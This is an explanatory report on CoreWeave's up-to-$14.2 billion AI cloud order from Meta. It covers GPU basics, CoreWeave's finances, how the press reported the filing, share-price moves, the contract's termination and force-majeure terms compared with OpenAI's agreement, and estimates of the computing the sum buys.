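# CoreWeave's $14.2 billion AI cloud contract with Meta

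## What does CoreWeave sell, and who buys it?

On 25 September 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ordered up to about $14.2 billion of computing from CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave disclosed the order, which runs through December 2031, on 30 September. "Up to" is the company's own wording, which CoreWeave (2025) repeated in a results filing that November. By comparison, CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 was $1.9 billion.

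### GPUs, training and inference

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires working out the colour of millions of dots, almost all of which can be calculated independently. A CPU, the main processor of an ordinary computer, is better at long chains of instructions where each step depends on the one before. GPUs suit AI models because a model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it mostly means multiplying those numbers by others, with most of the multiplications independent of each other.

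Training builds the model. The computer runs data through the model, measures how far the result is from the correct output, adjusts the model's numbers slightly, and repeats this many times. Inference runs the finished model for its users. When someone types a question, the model produces an answer without changing its numbers.

Both can need more than one GPU, partly because the largest models don't fit in a single GPU's memory. For training, time is a bigger constraint than memory. Suppose a training run takes 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and one GPU can do 10^15 a second at its theoretical peak. Real systems typically reach only 35% to 45% of their peak, according to CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, the document for its March 2025 public share offering. At 40%, one GPU would need more than 3,000 years. A cluster of 32,000 GPUs would need about five weeks, if splitting up the work added no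 delay.

GPUs that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so a slow link or a dead chip can delay all the others. Parts fail often, and a failure can stop the whole job. A 32,000-GPU cluster may need about 600 miles of fibre-optic cable and around 80,000 fibre connections, depending on how the operator lays out the building.

Inference tolerates hardware faults better than training does. A single request uses far fewer GPUs than a training run, so an operator can spread the work over many separate groups of machines, and if one group fails, the rest keep running. Demand for inference also continues for as long as people use the model, whereas a training run ends.

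### What the customer rents

CoreWeave fills data centres, some owned and some leased, with GPUs from Nvidia, a chip designer that is also a CoreWeave shareholder. The GPUs come in servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, and CoreWeave has said it can have new servers ready for customers as little as two weeks after delivery. It also provides the networking, data storage, electricity, cooling and software, so customers can start work without assembling any of this themselves.

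Outsiders are likely to underrate how much electricity CoreWeave's business needs. At the end of 2024 the company had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres, running on a little over 360 megawatts of active power. That is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power used by everything around it, or about as much as a small electric heater running day and night. This is why companies in the business usually give their size in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). "Active" power is already feeding data centres, while "contracted" power also includes supply that CoreWeave has secured but can't use yet, often because the building isn't finished.

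Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Liquid removes heat better than air, which lets an operator fit more GPUs into each rack, the standard cabinet that holds servers. CoreWeave has been installing liquid cooling in its newer sites where it can.

One layer of CoreWeave's software divides the work among the machines and lets a customer run training and inference side by side on the same cluster. Another tests each server before the customer gets it and then monitors it for faults, so that staff can replace a failing machine before it stops a job. CoreWeave also offers "bare metal" servers, which run the customer's programs directly, without the extra layer of software that ordinary clouds use to share one machine among several customers.

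In a document written to sell shares, CoreWeave claimed that its service gets up to about 20% more useful work from the same chips than rivals' services do, based on its own internal tests. It also cited a June 2023 result on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, where its cluster finished a training test in eleven minutes, 29 times faster than the next competitor. That result is evidence that CoreWeave could make a big cluster work. But a cluster with more GPUs finishes sooner, so the result doesn't show how much better CoreWeave's service was per chip.

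Customers can buy computing on demand or reserve it. On-demand customers pay only for what they use and make no commitment, so CoreWeave bears the loss when chips sit idle. CoreWeave sets reserved capacity aside for one customer for a fixed period and sells it on take-or-pay terms, which means the customer pays for all of it whether or not they use it.

Reserved contracts, which typically run for two to five years, brought in 96% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*, a trade magazine's guide to the company's listing papers. According to notes on CoreWeave by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, the usual customer takes whole clusters for about four years, pays 15% to 25% in advance and pays the rest monthly. When a contract ends, CoreWeave still has the chips, which are by then several years old. It plans to sign up another customer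 for them or move them into the on-demand pool.

### Neoclouds and hyperscalers

A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI. CoreWeave is the best known, and Crusoe and Lambda are smaller competitors. A hyperscaler is one of the largest operators of data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. CoreWeave has trademarked the phrase "AI Hyperscaler", but journalists generally call the company a neocloud.

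CoreWeave argues that hyperscalers built their clouds around websites, databases and online shops, which run on CPUs, and that a cloud designed for GPUs from the start will do AI work better. The argument has some merit, though hyperscalers can buy the same chips and hire engineers too. The two groups differ more in how they fund their data centres. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, says that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta pay for theirs out of the cash that their businesses generate. Neoclouds buy the same chips and wait in the same queues for a grid connection, but they have to raise the money from others.

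The two groups also trade with each other. Microsoft, which rents out computing itself, accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Meta was a customer by March 2025, half a year before the $14.2 billion order. Other customers at that time included the AI developers OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, the computer company IBM, and Nvidia, which rents back some of the chips it designed. Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in CoreWeave, uses CoreWeave to train its own models. In April 2026 Anthropic signed up for capacity to run its Claude models for users.

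CoreWeave has few customers for a company of its size, and the two largest provided about 77% of its revenue in 2024. Many more businesses use its GPUs indirectly, since anyone who pays for a model from one of CoreWeave's customers may be running it on those GPUs.

### From cryptocurrency to the stock market

Three commodities traders, Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, founded the company with Peter Salanki in September 2017. It was called Atlantic Crypto, and it mined ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners ran calculations that secured the currency's records, and the network paid them in new coins. They used GPUs because the chips were good at those calculations. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, mining became much less profitable, and the founders were left with a large stock of GPUs. In December 2019 they renamed the company CoreWeave and turned to renting out the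 chips.

CoreWeave's revenue was only $16 million in 2022. That summer, it spent around $100 million on Nvidia's newest chip, the H100, so it had GPUs to offer when demand for AI computing surged. Revenue rose to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024. Losses also rose, from $31 million in 2022 to $863 million in 2024, as the company kept buying equipment before that equipment brought in income.

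CoreWeave's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 28 March 2025. The company raised $1.5 billion by selling shares at $40 each, but had hoped to raise as much as $2.7 billion. Venturo, McBee and Intrator, who is now chief executive, together kept about 80% of the votes.

### How big CoreWeave is

CoreWeave's customers sign for years at a time, so the company reports a backlog, its own count of the revenue it still expects from signed contracts. Most of the backlog consists of remaining performance obligations, the accounting term for what customers have committed to buy and CoreWeave has not yet delivered. The rest is CoreWeave's estimate of further revenue from those contracts. In the quarter of the Meta order, the backlog was $55.6 billion, of which CoreWeave put remaining performance obligations at $50 billion on its results call.

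That total had been about $30 billion three months earlier. Gerut (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Wall Street had expected $50 billion. At its full value, Meta's order would be about a quarter of the $55.6 billion.

The table compares CoreWeave in the quarter when Meta signed with the most recent figures.

| | July to September 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $1.36 billion | $3.66 billion (July to September 2026) |
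| Net loss in the quarter | $110 million | $709 million (July to September 2026) |
| Active power | about 590 megawatts | 1.5 gigawatts (June 2026) |
| Contracted power | 2.9 gigawatts | about 3.7 gigawatts (June 2026) |
| Backlog | $55.6 billion | about $132.5 billion (third-quarter 2026 results) |

Revenue in 2025 was up 134% on the year before, and a year later it had grown by another 168%. The title of Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* (2025) overstates the first increase, since a 134% rise makes revenue 2.3 times as large. The latest power figures come from The Energy Mag, and the autumn 2026 results come from Wheatley's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026). Wheatley also reports that the company expects revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026.

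The backlog equals about ten years of revenue at the rate forecast for 2026, but most of the contracts behind it last only a few years each. CoreWeave has to become much larger soon to fulfill them on schedule. Customers have signed for a great deal of computing that it can't yet deliver, and in June 2026 more than half of its contracted power was still not in use.

Building the rest requires capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on these assets, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). That is nearly three times the revenue it expects for 2026. CoreWeave has borrowed much of the difference, and its net interest expense in the third quarter of 2026 was $846 million, more than its loss for the quarter.

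Some of that borrowing is in bonds, which investors can resell to each other. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at its current price. It rises when the price falls, because the new buyer pays less for the same payments. For example, suppose a bond with one year left will pay back $100 plus $9 of interest. Someone who buys it for $100 makes $9, a yield of 9%. If worried holders sell and the price drops to $94, the next buyer still collects $109 and makes $15 on $94, a yield of about 16%. If the bond had five years left and paid the same $9 a year, its price would have to fall to about $77 to yield about 16%.

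The company that issued the bond still pays the same interest on it, but issuing another costs more, since few investors will lend to a company at 9% when they can earn 16% by buying its existing bonds. Wheatley reports that the yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds had risen above 16% by November 2026.

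## What did Meta and CoreWeave sign in September 2025?

On 25 September 2025, Meta and CoreWeave signed an order form, which sets the quantity, price and dates for a single purchase. The general terms come from a master services agreement that applies to all of Meta's orders from CoreWeave. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, signed that agreement on 8 December 2023. Kevin Salvadori, a Meta vice president for infrastructure supply and engineering, signed it on 10 December, and it took effect that day.

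CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* is public, except for details the company withheld as confidential, such as the cap on each side's liability. But the order form takes precedence where the two conflict, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from CoreWeave's own summary.

### The filing

CoreWeave published that summary on 30 September in a Form 8-K, the report that companies listed in the United States file when something important happens between quarterly reports. They file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, which puts it online. Most of these reports are due within four business days. The first business day after the event counts as day one, according to *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2017), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale. CoreWeave therefore had until Wednesday 1 October, and it filed a day early.

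One part of the form is for important agreements outside the ordinary course of business. Renting out GPUs is CoreWeave's ordinary business, but a company may still have to report major customer contracts it depends on, according to the legal website Securities Lawyer 101. At its full value, Meta's order was more than seven times CoreWeave's 2024 revenue, so leaving it out would have been hard to defend.

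TipRanks, a stock-market website, reproduced the main passage of the filing. CoreWeave fulfils Meta's orders for reserved capacity, which the companies can amend if both agree. Meta has "initially committed" to pay up to about $14.2 billion through 14 December 2031. It can also expand that commitment "materially" through 2032 in return for more computing capacity. The commitment is subject to termination and to CoreWeave meeting delivery and availability requirements. The passage does not include the number of GPUs, their location or a payment timetable.

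### "Up to", "initially" and "subject to"

The words "up to" make $14.2 billion the maximum. CoreWeave gave no minimum and didn't explain why the total might be lower. Late delivery is one likely reason. For example, Meta might reserve computing that costs $2.4 billion a year, and CoreWeave might deliver it six months late. If the end date stays fixed and Meta pays only for what it receives, CoreWeave would lose $1.2 billion of revenue.

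CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), on the next order from Meta, has very similar wording, but there Meta "initially committed" to pay approximately $21 billion, with no "up to". (That sum includes Meta's use of an option from an earlier order form.) So the "up to" in 2025 doesn't seem to be just a habit of CoreWeave's lawyers. Perhaps part of the 2025 total could vary in a way that the 2026 total can't, or someone may just have drafted the sentence differently.

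"Initially" means the total can grow if Meta uses its option or the two companies agree to change the order. Meta can also let the option lapse and owe nothing for the extra computing. CoreWeave didn't publish the option's size or price, and "materially" is too vague to put a number on. So $14.2 billion is the most that Meta committed to pay at first, and it could end up paying less or more.

"Subject to" introduces the conditions. Either company can end the agreement for cause, for example if the other commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. CoreWeave also has to deliver the computing and keep it available. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter's study of the company's filed contracts, concludes that a customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering. This is compatible with CoreWeave's take-or-pay terms, which require a customer to pay even for machines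 it leaves idle, but only once CoreWeave has provided them.

### What the headlines left out

Most headlines that day had none of these qualifiers. Typical examples are Reuters' *CoreWeave signs $14 billion AI infrastructure deal with Meta* and, in a New Jersey business paper, *CoreWeave inks $14.2B AI cloud deal with Meta* (Fazelpoor, 2025). "$14 billion deal" is a fair label for the order in a short headline, but some of the articles were no more careful. Kachwala reported in the Reuters story that Meta "has committed to pay around $14.2 billion", which presents a maximum as an estimate.

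The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported in *Meta strikes expanded $14.2B AI infrastructure deal with CoreWeave* (2025) that the contract "requires Meta to pay" the full amount and lets Meta extend the deal by a year, to December 2032. But CoreWeave described this as an option for additional capacity. A plain extension would give Meta another year on machines that CoreWeave already had running, whereas additional capacity may require CoreWeave to find more chips and power, and the money to pay for them.

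TipRanks kept both "initially" and "up to" in its headline. On LinkedIn, CoreWeave also described the agreement as "worth up to $14.2 billion", according to PYMNTS's *AI Hyperscaler CoreWeave Signs $14.2 Billion Deal With Meta*.

### What Intrator told Bloomberg

In an interview with Bloomberg, Intrator said that CoreWeave would give Meta access to Nvidia's GB300 systems, then the latest. He said of Meta, "They loved our infrastructure in earlier contracts and came back for more" (*CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand*, 2025). Many news stories included both details from this interview.

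A GB300 is a rack-scale system, a whole cabinet of chips that Nvidia designed to work as one machine. In the main passage of the filing, CoreWeave promised "cloud computing capacity" without naming a chip. The order form probably names one, because the master services agreement defines reserved computing as a specified amount and type of equipment. Bloomberg's account doesn't give what share of the order would be GB300s. The order runs for more than six years, so some of the later capacity could use newer chips.

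Several outlets blended the two sources. *CoreWeave soars as company lands blockbuster $14.2 bln deal with Meta Platforms* (2025), a market note from Briefing.com, kept the qualifiers on the $14.2 billion figure but listed the GB300 systems with it, as if CoreWeave had announced both.

The filing supports Intrator's claim that Meta was a returning customer, since Meta placed the new order under an agreement that was almost two years old. It is harder to know whether Meta "loved" the infrastructure. SiliconANGLE noted that big technology companies were scrambling for computing capacity at the time. Meta may have come back mainly because CoreWeave had some to offer.

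Meta gave Bloomberg no comment. It also didn't immediately respond to Reuters or the technology site TechRepublic, according to *Meta Inks $14.2B AI Infrastructure Deal With CoreWeave* (Crouse, 2025). The details of the deal that these outlets published therefore came from CoreWeave.

### The publicity clause

In the master services agreement, CoreWeave promised not to use Meta's name or logo and not to issue public announcements or press releases about Meta or the agreement. It also promised not to confirm or comment on information about them. The clause's only exception lets CoreWeave include Meta in its customer list if Meta approves, and Meta can withdraw its approval at any time. Elsewhere, the agreement lets either company disclose confidential information when a law or regulation requires it, if the company first makes a reasonable effort to warn the other.

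These terms may explain why CoreWeave disclosed the order in a regulatory filing, though this is an inference from the contract and the evidence for it is mixed. In its favour, CoreWeave announced a $6.5 billion order from OpenAI in a press release five days earlier, but seems to have issued none for Meta's much larger order.

However, CoreWeave did talk publicly about Meta. Its chief executive gave an interview, its LinkedIn post named Meta and linked to Bloomberg's story, and it emailed a statement to TechRepublic. A representative also confirmed the deal to reporters, according to CNBC's *CoreWeave stock climbs 8% after company lands $14 billion deal with Meta* (2025). On a plain reading, the clause forbids all of this. Meta had presumably agreed to it, since CoreWeave is unlikely to have broken its contract with a major customer so openly. But if Meta would accept an interview, it could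 have accepted a press release too. CoreWeave did issue one in April 2026, about Meta's next order under the same agreement.

News of the deal came out before the filing. Fazelpoor credits Bloomberg with reporting it first, and the earliest stories, from about 8:40 a.m. in New York, relied on media reports or on the interview. CoreWeave would probably have had to file regardless of what its contract with Meta said about publicity, so the publicity clause explains at most why there was no press release.

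The agreement treats the terms of every order form as CoreWeave's confidential information, which Meta has to protect. This may be one reason Meta had nothing to add.

### How the share prices moved

News stories gave very different figures for the rise in CoreWeave's shares on 30 September, mostly because reporters checked the price at different times of day. The table lists the figures in order, with percentages measured from the previous day's close.

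| Time in New York | CoreWeave | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Close on 29 September | $122.52 | $743.40 |
| Before the market opened at 9:30 | up about 10% | little changed |
| At the open | $136.21 (up 11.2%) | $742.25 (down 0.2%) |
| By about 9:38 | up as much as 15.9% | down as much as 1.9% |
| Furthest point of the day | $142.67 (up 16.4%) | $726.30 (down 2.3%) |
| Close on 30 September | $136.85 (up 11.7%) | $734.38 (down 1.2%) |

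The premarket figures come from Capital Brief's *CoreWeave shares jump 10% on USD14b Meta deal*, the 9:38 figures from Bloomberg, and the prices from Stock Analysis' *CoreWeave Stock Price History* (2025) and *Meta Platforms Stock Price History* (2025). CNBC's 8% was an earlier premarket reading. The 15% in the Reuters story and the 13% that Crouse took from CNBC are both higher than the closing gain.

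Kachwala put CoreWeave's market value at $60 billion before the news, so a rise of 11.7% added about $7 billion. That is about half the maximum value of Meta's order, which is a lot given that CoreWeave has to pay for chips, electricity and interest out of the revenue from it. Investors may also have been pricing in the option or the chance that other large customers would follow. Some of the gain may have been unrelated to Meta, since the wider market also closed higher that day and Nvidia's shares reached a record, according to Schwab Network's *Stock Market Today* (2025).

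CoreWeave's shares were also generally volatile. They rose 16.9% on 10 September, then fell 5% on 25 September, the day of the OpenAI announcement, and another 5% the day after. Much of the rise on 30 September made up for those losses, and the closing price was 2.6% above that of 24 September. But about 71 million CoreWeave shares changed hands that day, three times as many as the day before and more than on any other day between mid-August and late October.

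Meta's fall is weak evidence about the deal. Its shares had dropped on six of the previous seven trading days, several times by more than 1.2%. The contract's $14.2 billion over six years is also small compared with the $72 billion Meta had said it might spend on capital expenditure in 2025 alone.

CoreWeave's shares had lost the whole gain by 22 October 2025, when they closed at $121.53, but recovered to $134.80 by 28 October. Equibles' *CoreWeave, Inc* (2026) lists a close of $53.13 on 13 November 2026, 61% below the close on the day of the announcement.

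## How firmly is Meta bound to pay?

Meta probably can't cancel its order just because it no longer wants the computing capacity. It has ways to end the order if CoreWeave fails to deliver, and CoreWeave would then bear most of the loss. Both conclusions rest mainly on the master services agreement that CoreWeave published with its September 2025 filing. Since the unpublished order form overrides that agreement, any of the terms below could differ for this order.

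The agreement is also generic for a $14.2 billion purchase. The companies signed it when CoreWeave was much smaller, and it includes terms such as a requirement that Meta update its billing details if its credit card expires. It has no explicit take-or-pay clause. The order form sets the payment terms for reserved computing, so it probably contains Meta's basic promise to pay for machines it leaves idle.

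### How the contract can end

The agreement runs until every order under it has expired or ended. Under section 11, either company can end it early if the other commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within a set number of days after written notice. CoreWeave blacked out the number of days. Either company can also end the agreement if the other becomes the subject of a bankruptcy petition or a similar proceeding. The agreement doesn't define a material breach for this purpose, so unless the order form does, a New York court would have to decide whether, for example, a three-month delay at one site was serious enough.

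Many service contracts also allow "termination for convenience", which lets the customer leave at any time, usually after giving notice and sometimes for a fee. Section 11 includes no such right, and CoreWeave blacked out only the number of days there.

The order form could still let Meta terminate without cause, but this seems unlikely. When CoreWeave disclosed Meta's next order, in April 2026, it made Meta's commitment subject to "any termination described below" but described only termination for cause. Lenders have also relied on Meta's promises. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) puts the Meta contracts behind that loan at $19 billion or more, which is too much for the September order alone. The lenders presumably read the unpublished order forms, and they probably would not have lent so much if Meta could cancel at will.

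The contract lets Meta leave if CoreWeave becomes insolvent, but US bankruptcy law often overrides such clauses. A bankrupt CoreWeave might therefore be able to hold Meta to the contract as long as it kept delivering. If Meta did leave, it would probably have to wait for its refund along with CoreWeave's other creditors.

Meta also has little room to pressure CoreWeave by withholding money. Section 12 forbids it to hold back a payment or deduct sums it thinks CoreWeave owes it. If Meta misses a set number of payments within a set period (CoreWeave redacted both figures), CoreWeave can terminate immediately, without giving Meta another chance to catch up. CoreWeave can also suspend the service over late payment. Meta can insist on a correct invoice, but if it is unhappy with the service itself, it must keep paying during the dispute or risk being in breach.

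### Who pays if it ends early

If CoreWeave ends the agreement because Meta breached it, Meta owes all remaining fees on every order. CoreWeave can then sell the reserved servers or set them up for another customer, and it deducts the resulting revenue from Meta's bill. If Meta ends the agreement because CoreWeave breached it, Meta owes fees only up to the termination date, and CoreWeave refunds whatever Meta has prepaid for the rest of the term.

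Suppose $8 billion of fees remain when the contract ends, and CoreWeave earns $5 billion by reselling the capacity. Meta owes the other $3 billion if it was in breach, but none of it if CoreWeave was. The table varies the resale revenue and ignores prepayments and the cost of running the machines.

| Resale revenue | Meta owes, if Meta was in breach | CoreWeave's total, if Meta was in breach | CoreWeave's total, if CoreWeave was in breach |
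|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8 billion | $8 billion | $0 |
| $2 billion | $6 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| $5 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| $8 billion | $0 | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The companies would be disputing the difference between the last two columns. It is largest when the resale market is weak, which is also when Meta would be most likely to want to leave. In the bottom row, CoreWeave would probably keep the extra $2 billion, because resale revenue only reduces what Meta owes and the agreement gives Meta no share of a surplus.

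If Meta had already prepaid CoreWeave $1 billion for the unused years, CoreWeave could count that towards the $3 billion and bill Meta for only $2 billion more. If CoreWeave had breached the contract instead, it would have to return the $1 billion.

The wording leaves some room for dispute. CoreWeave "may" resell the servers, but the agreement doesn't oblige it to try. The agreement deducts only revenue from "transfers or sales" of the servers, so Meta might have to argue that renting them to someone else counts. It also sets no deadline for Meta to pay the remaining fees and gives no discount for paying them years early.

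These terms give Meta little reason to break the contract to switch to a cheaper supplier. Suppose the market price of computing halves, so Meta could buy the remaining $8 billion worth elsewhere for $4 billion. If Meta stops paying and CoreWeave terminates, CoreWeave can resell the capacity for about $4 billion, and Meta owes the other $4 billion. Meta also pays the new supplier $4 billion, for a total of $8 billion.

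The calculation is different if Meta doesn't need the computing at all. Meta can't sublet the machines without CoreWeave's approval, so leaving them idle would cost it the full $8 billion. If Meta broke the contract and CoreWeave resold the capacity for $5 billion, Meta would lose only $3 billion. But CoreWeave could refuse to terminate and keep billing Meta, and a termination could end orders that Meta still wanted. A negotiated buyout therefore seems more likely than a deliberate breach.

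If CoreWeave is at fault, the refund may be most of what Meta can recover. Section 9 rules out claims for lost profits, business interruption and "cover" (the cost of buying a replacement elsewhere). If computing prices had risen in the meantime, Meta would normally bear the increase. CoreWeave blacked out the caps on each company's total liability and a passage that may contain further exceptions.

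Those caps don't limit Meta's ordinary fees, but they might limit what it owes after a termination. The exception covers only payments due under the fees section, and the duty to pay the remaining fees is in the termination section. A court could well decide that the companies never meant to cap that amount. But with billions of dollars at stake, Meta's lawyers would probably argue that the caps apply.

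### Power shortages, takeovers and outages

The agreement's force majeure clause, Section 15(b), excuses only CoreWeave when events outside its control stop it from performing. These events include floods, earthquakes, pandemics, strikes, denial-of-service attacks and any "regional shortage of adequate power". The power shortage is probably the most important, because CoreWeave has sold far more computing than it currently has the electricity to supply. CoreWeave has to warn Meta promptly, make reasonable efforts to overcome the problem and keep providing whatever it can.

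If a shortage lasts long enough, Meta owes nothing more for the missing computing until CoreWeave fully restores the service. After a prolonged failure, Meta can also terminate "without cost or liability" and recover all prepaid fees. CoreWeave redacted how long Meta has to wait in each case. On a plain reading, Meta might have to pay for missing computing during the first days or weeks of a shortage. The order form may be more favorable to Meta, since CoreWeave's summary of it makes Meta's commitment conditional on delivery and availability.

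That exit applies to the whole agreement. Taken literally, it could let Meta use a long power shortage at one data centre to get out of orders that CoreWeave was fulfilling elsewhere. CoreWeave seems unlikely to have accepted this for contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, so later order forms may well have narrowed it.

Meta can also end the agreement if one of its direct competitors takes control of CoreWeave or buys nearly all its assets, even if the service has been flawless. CoreWeave has the same right if one of its competitors takes over Meta. The agreement doesn't define a direct competitor. Google, which competes with Meta in advertising and AI, would surely count, but Nvidia would be harder to classify. The refund rules in section 11 cover only terminations under that section, so it is unclear what would happen to money Meta had prepaid. Some of the companies that could most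 easily afford CoreWeave might lose one of its largest customers by buying it.

Ordinary faults are the hardest part to judge because the service level terms, which set how reliably the machines must run, are in an exhibit that CoreWeave listed but didn't publish. The main agreement allows a 48-hour maintenance window every quarter, or about 2% of the time. It also allows shorter planned interruptions and emergency work, with no stated limit on either. CoreWeave isn't liable for damages from any of these.

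The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS gave some idea of the contract's undisclosed terms when it rated the $8.5 billion loan. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, a May 2026 newsletter post that recommends betting against CoreWeave's bonds, quotes its comments. According to the quoted passage, the customer deducts money from its payments when CoreWeave misses availability thresholds, but DBRS considered those thresholds "highly achievable", and CoreWeave is allowed some downtime before deductions start. If DBRS was right, occasional faults should cost CoreWeave little. Although a harsher reading of the contract would support its recommendation, the post concedes that public documents don't show how bad the service must get before it becomes a material breach.

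### How OpenAI's agreement differs

CoreWeave has also published an agreement with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025. It has the same basic structure, and OpenAI can't withhold disputed sums by offsetting them against other debts either. But it is more detailed, and OpenAI got better terms on several points.

| | Meta (December 2023) | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Right to leave at will | none in the published text | none in the published text |
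| Time to fix a breach | blacked out | blacked out, but longer for a company that is trying hard to fix it (except for unpaid fees) |
| Bill if CoreWeave terminates | all remaining fees, less resale revenue | partly blacked out, less resale revenue |
| CoreWeave's duty to resell | none stated | "best efforts", but not on commercially unreasonable terms |
| Service after termination | no provision | continues for a transition period, which OpenAI pays for |
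| Fees during force majeure | stop after a blacked-out period | stop at once for computing not provided |
| Exit after force majeure | after a blacked-out period, from the whole agreement | after 30 days, from the affected order |
| Exit if a competitor takes over | yes | none visible |
| Duty to warn of trouble paying | none | yes, if OpenAI expects to be unable to pay within four months |

The first row is less certain for OpenAI than for Meta. CoreWeave blacked out at least one whole passage in OpenAI's termination clause, and that passage could contain another right to leave. Another blacked-out passage follows OpenAI's terms on mergers and may deal with competitors.

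Some of the differences would matter a great deal in a dispute. If OpenAI thought CoreWeave was making too little effort to resell OpenAI's capacity, the two companies' chief executives would have to agree on how much effort was required. Meta's agreement has no such procedure. CoreWeave can suspend Meta's service at its own discretion for emergency maintenance or security, but it can suspend OpenAI's only for a short list of reasons, and OpenAI generally stops paying during a suspension. CoreWeave can also end one of Meta's orders on 30 days' notice, with a refund, if someone claims that the service infringes their intellectual property. Under OpenAI's agreement, CoreWeave can respond to such a claim by changing the service or buying a licence, but it has no right to cancel.

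On these terms, Meta looks more firmly bound than OpenAI, at least after Meta itself breaches the agreement. OpenAI's duty to warn of financial trouble is an exception because it protects CoreWeave, which may have worried less about Meta's ability to pay. The comparison is limited because OpenAI's agreement is 17 months newer, and Meta could have asked for similar improvements in its 2025 order form.

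### The late data centre

On 10 November 2025, about six weeks after Meta placed its order, Intrator told analysts that an outside developer was behind schedule on a data centre. This delayed a CoreWeave delivery, though probably not to Meta. Gerut reported that CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. The midpoint fell by $150 million, or about 3%.

The affected customer agreed to a new delivery schedule and a later end date, and Intrator said the contract would keep its full value. CoreWeave therefore expected to collect the same amount later. A delay like this still adds to the interest owed on borrowed money.

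Intrator didn't name the customer, but it was almost certainly OpenAI. On 31 December, CoreWeave and its lenders amended an existing loan to match the delivery timing described on the November call, according to a CoreWeave filing quoted in *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) identifies the contract behind the loan as one with OpenAI and refers to a second amendment of OpenAI's order form. This evidence doesn't rule out a smaller delay for Meta that CoreWeave never mentioned.

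The lenders' new terms give an idea of how seriously they took the delay. CoreWeave had to report to them every month until May 2026 and try to get its on-site construction consultant to confirm any updates. From February 2026, its billings and receipts from the contract over three months had to reach at least 85% of a forecast, although it could make up a shortfall with its own money. The forecast came from a financial model CoreWeave delivered by 20 November, ten days after the call, so it probably reflected the slower schedule. Before borrowing more, CoreWeave also had to certify something about OpenAI's amended order, but it redacted the details. OpenAI may have received new rights in return for waiting.

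OpenAI placed the delayed order under an agreement from March 2025, not the published one from May, so outsiders can't check whether it had the right to leave. They also don't know what Meta could do in the same position. Meta's agreement doesn't list a developer's delay as force majeure, but the list only gives examples, and CoreWeave could argue that the delay was outside its control. If that argument succeeded, the delay wouldn't count as a breach, and Meta would have to wait out the force majeure period before it could leave. If it failed, Meta could give notice of a breach and terminate if CoreWeave didn't fix it in time.

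CoreWeave kept the full value of the OpenAI contract because its customer agreed to wait. A customer is more likely to agree when computing is scarce and a replacement is hard to find. If computing were plentiful, a customer with the right to leave could use the same delay to demand a lower price or cancel. Meta doesn't seem to have been trying to leave its contract in the months after the delay, since it placed its larger order with CoreWeave on 31 March 2026.

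## How much computing does $14.2 billion buy?

Neither Meta nor CoreWeave has published the number of GPUs in the order, the power they need or the price Meta pays for them, so all three have to be estimated from similar deals. At $3 per GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour), $14.2 billion would pay for about 108,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for five years. With cooling, they would need about 230 megawatts, or two-fifths of the active power CoreWeave had when Meta signed.

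### The GB300 rack

The GB300 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia lists 20 terabytes of GPU memory per rack and another 17 terabytes attached to the CPUs. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. That is about seven times what one GPU can hold, but only a tenth of the rack's GPU memory.

The links between the GPUs let the rack work as one machine. According to *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, each GPU can exchange data with the others in its rack at 900 gigabytes a second. Its connection to the rest of the data centre runs at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, a ninth as fast. Customers therefore try to keep the GPUs that communicate most in the same rack.

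A rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, according to the server maker Supermicro (2026). The GPUs account for about 100 kilowatts of that, at up to 1,400 watts each. SemiAnalysis puts the total at 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, or about 153 kilowatts per rack, including the CPUs, network cards and a share of the cooling.

Nvidia projects that a data centre full of GB300 racks will have up to 50 times the "output" of one with its older Hopper chips. It gets this number by multiplying a tenfold gain in the speed each user sees by a fivefold gain in total output per megawatt. The fivefold gain measures how much more work a given power supply can do, but it comes from one model and compares different number formats. The improvement over the previous rack, the GB200, is smaller. SemiAnalysis finds that the GB300 has more memory and is faster at four-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for inference, but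 is no faster in the eight-bit and 16-bit formats.

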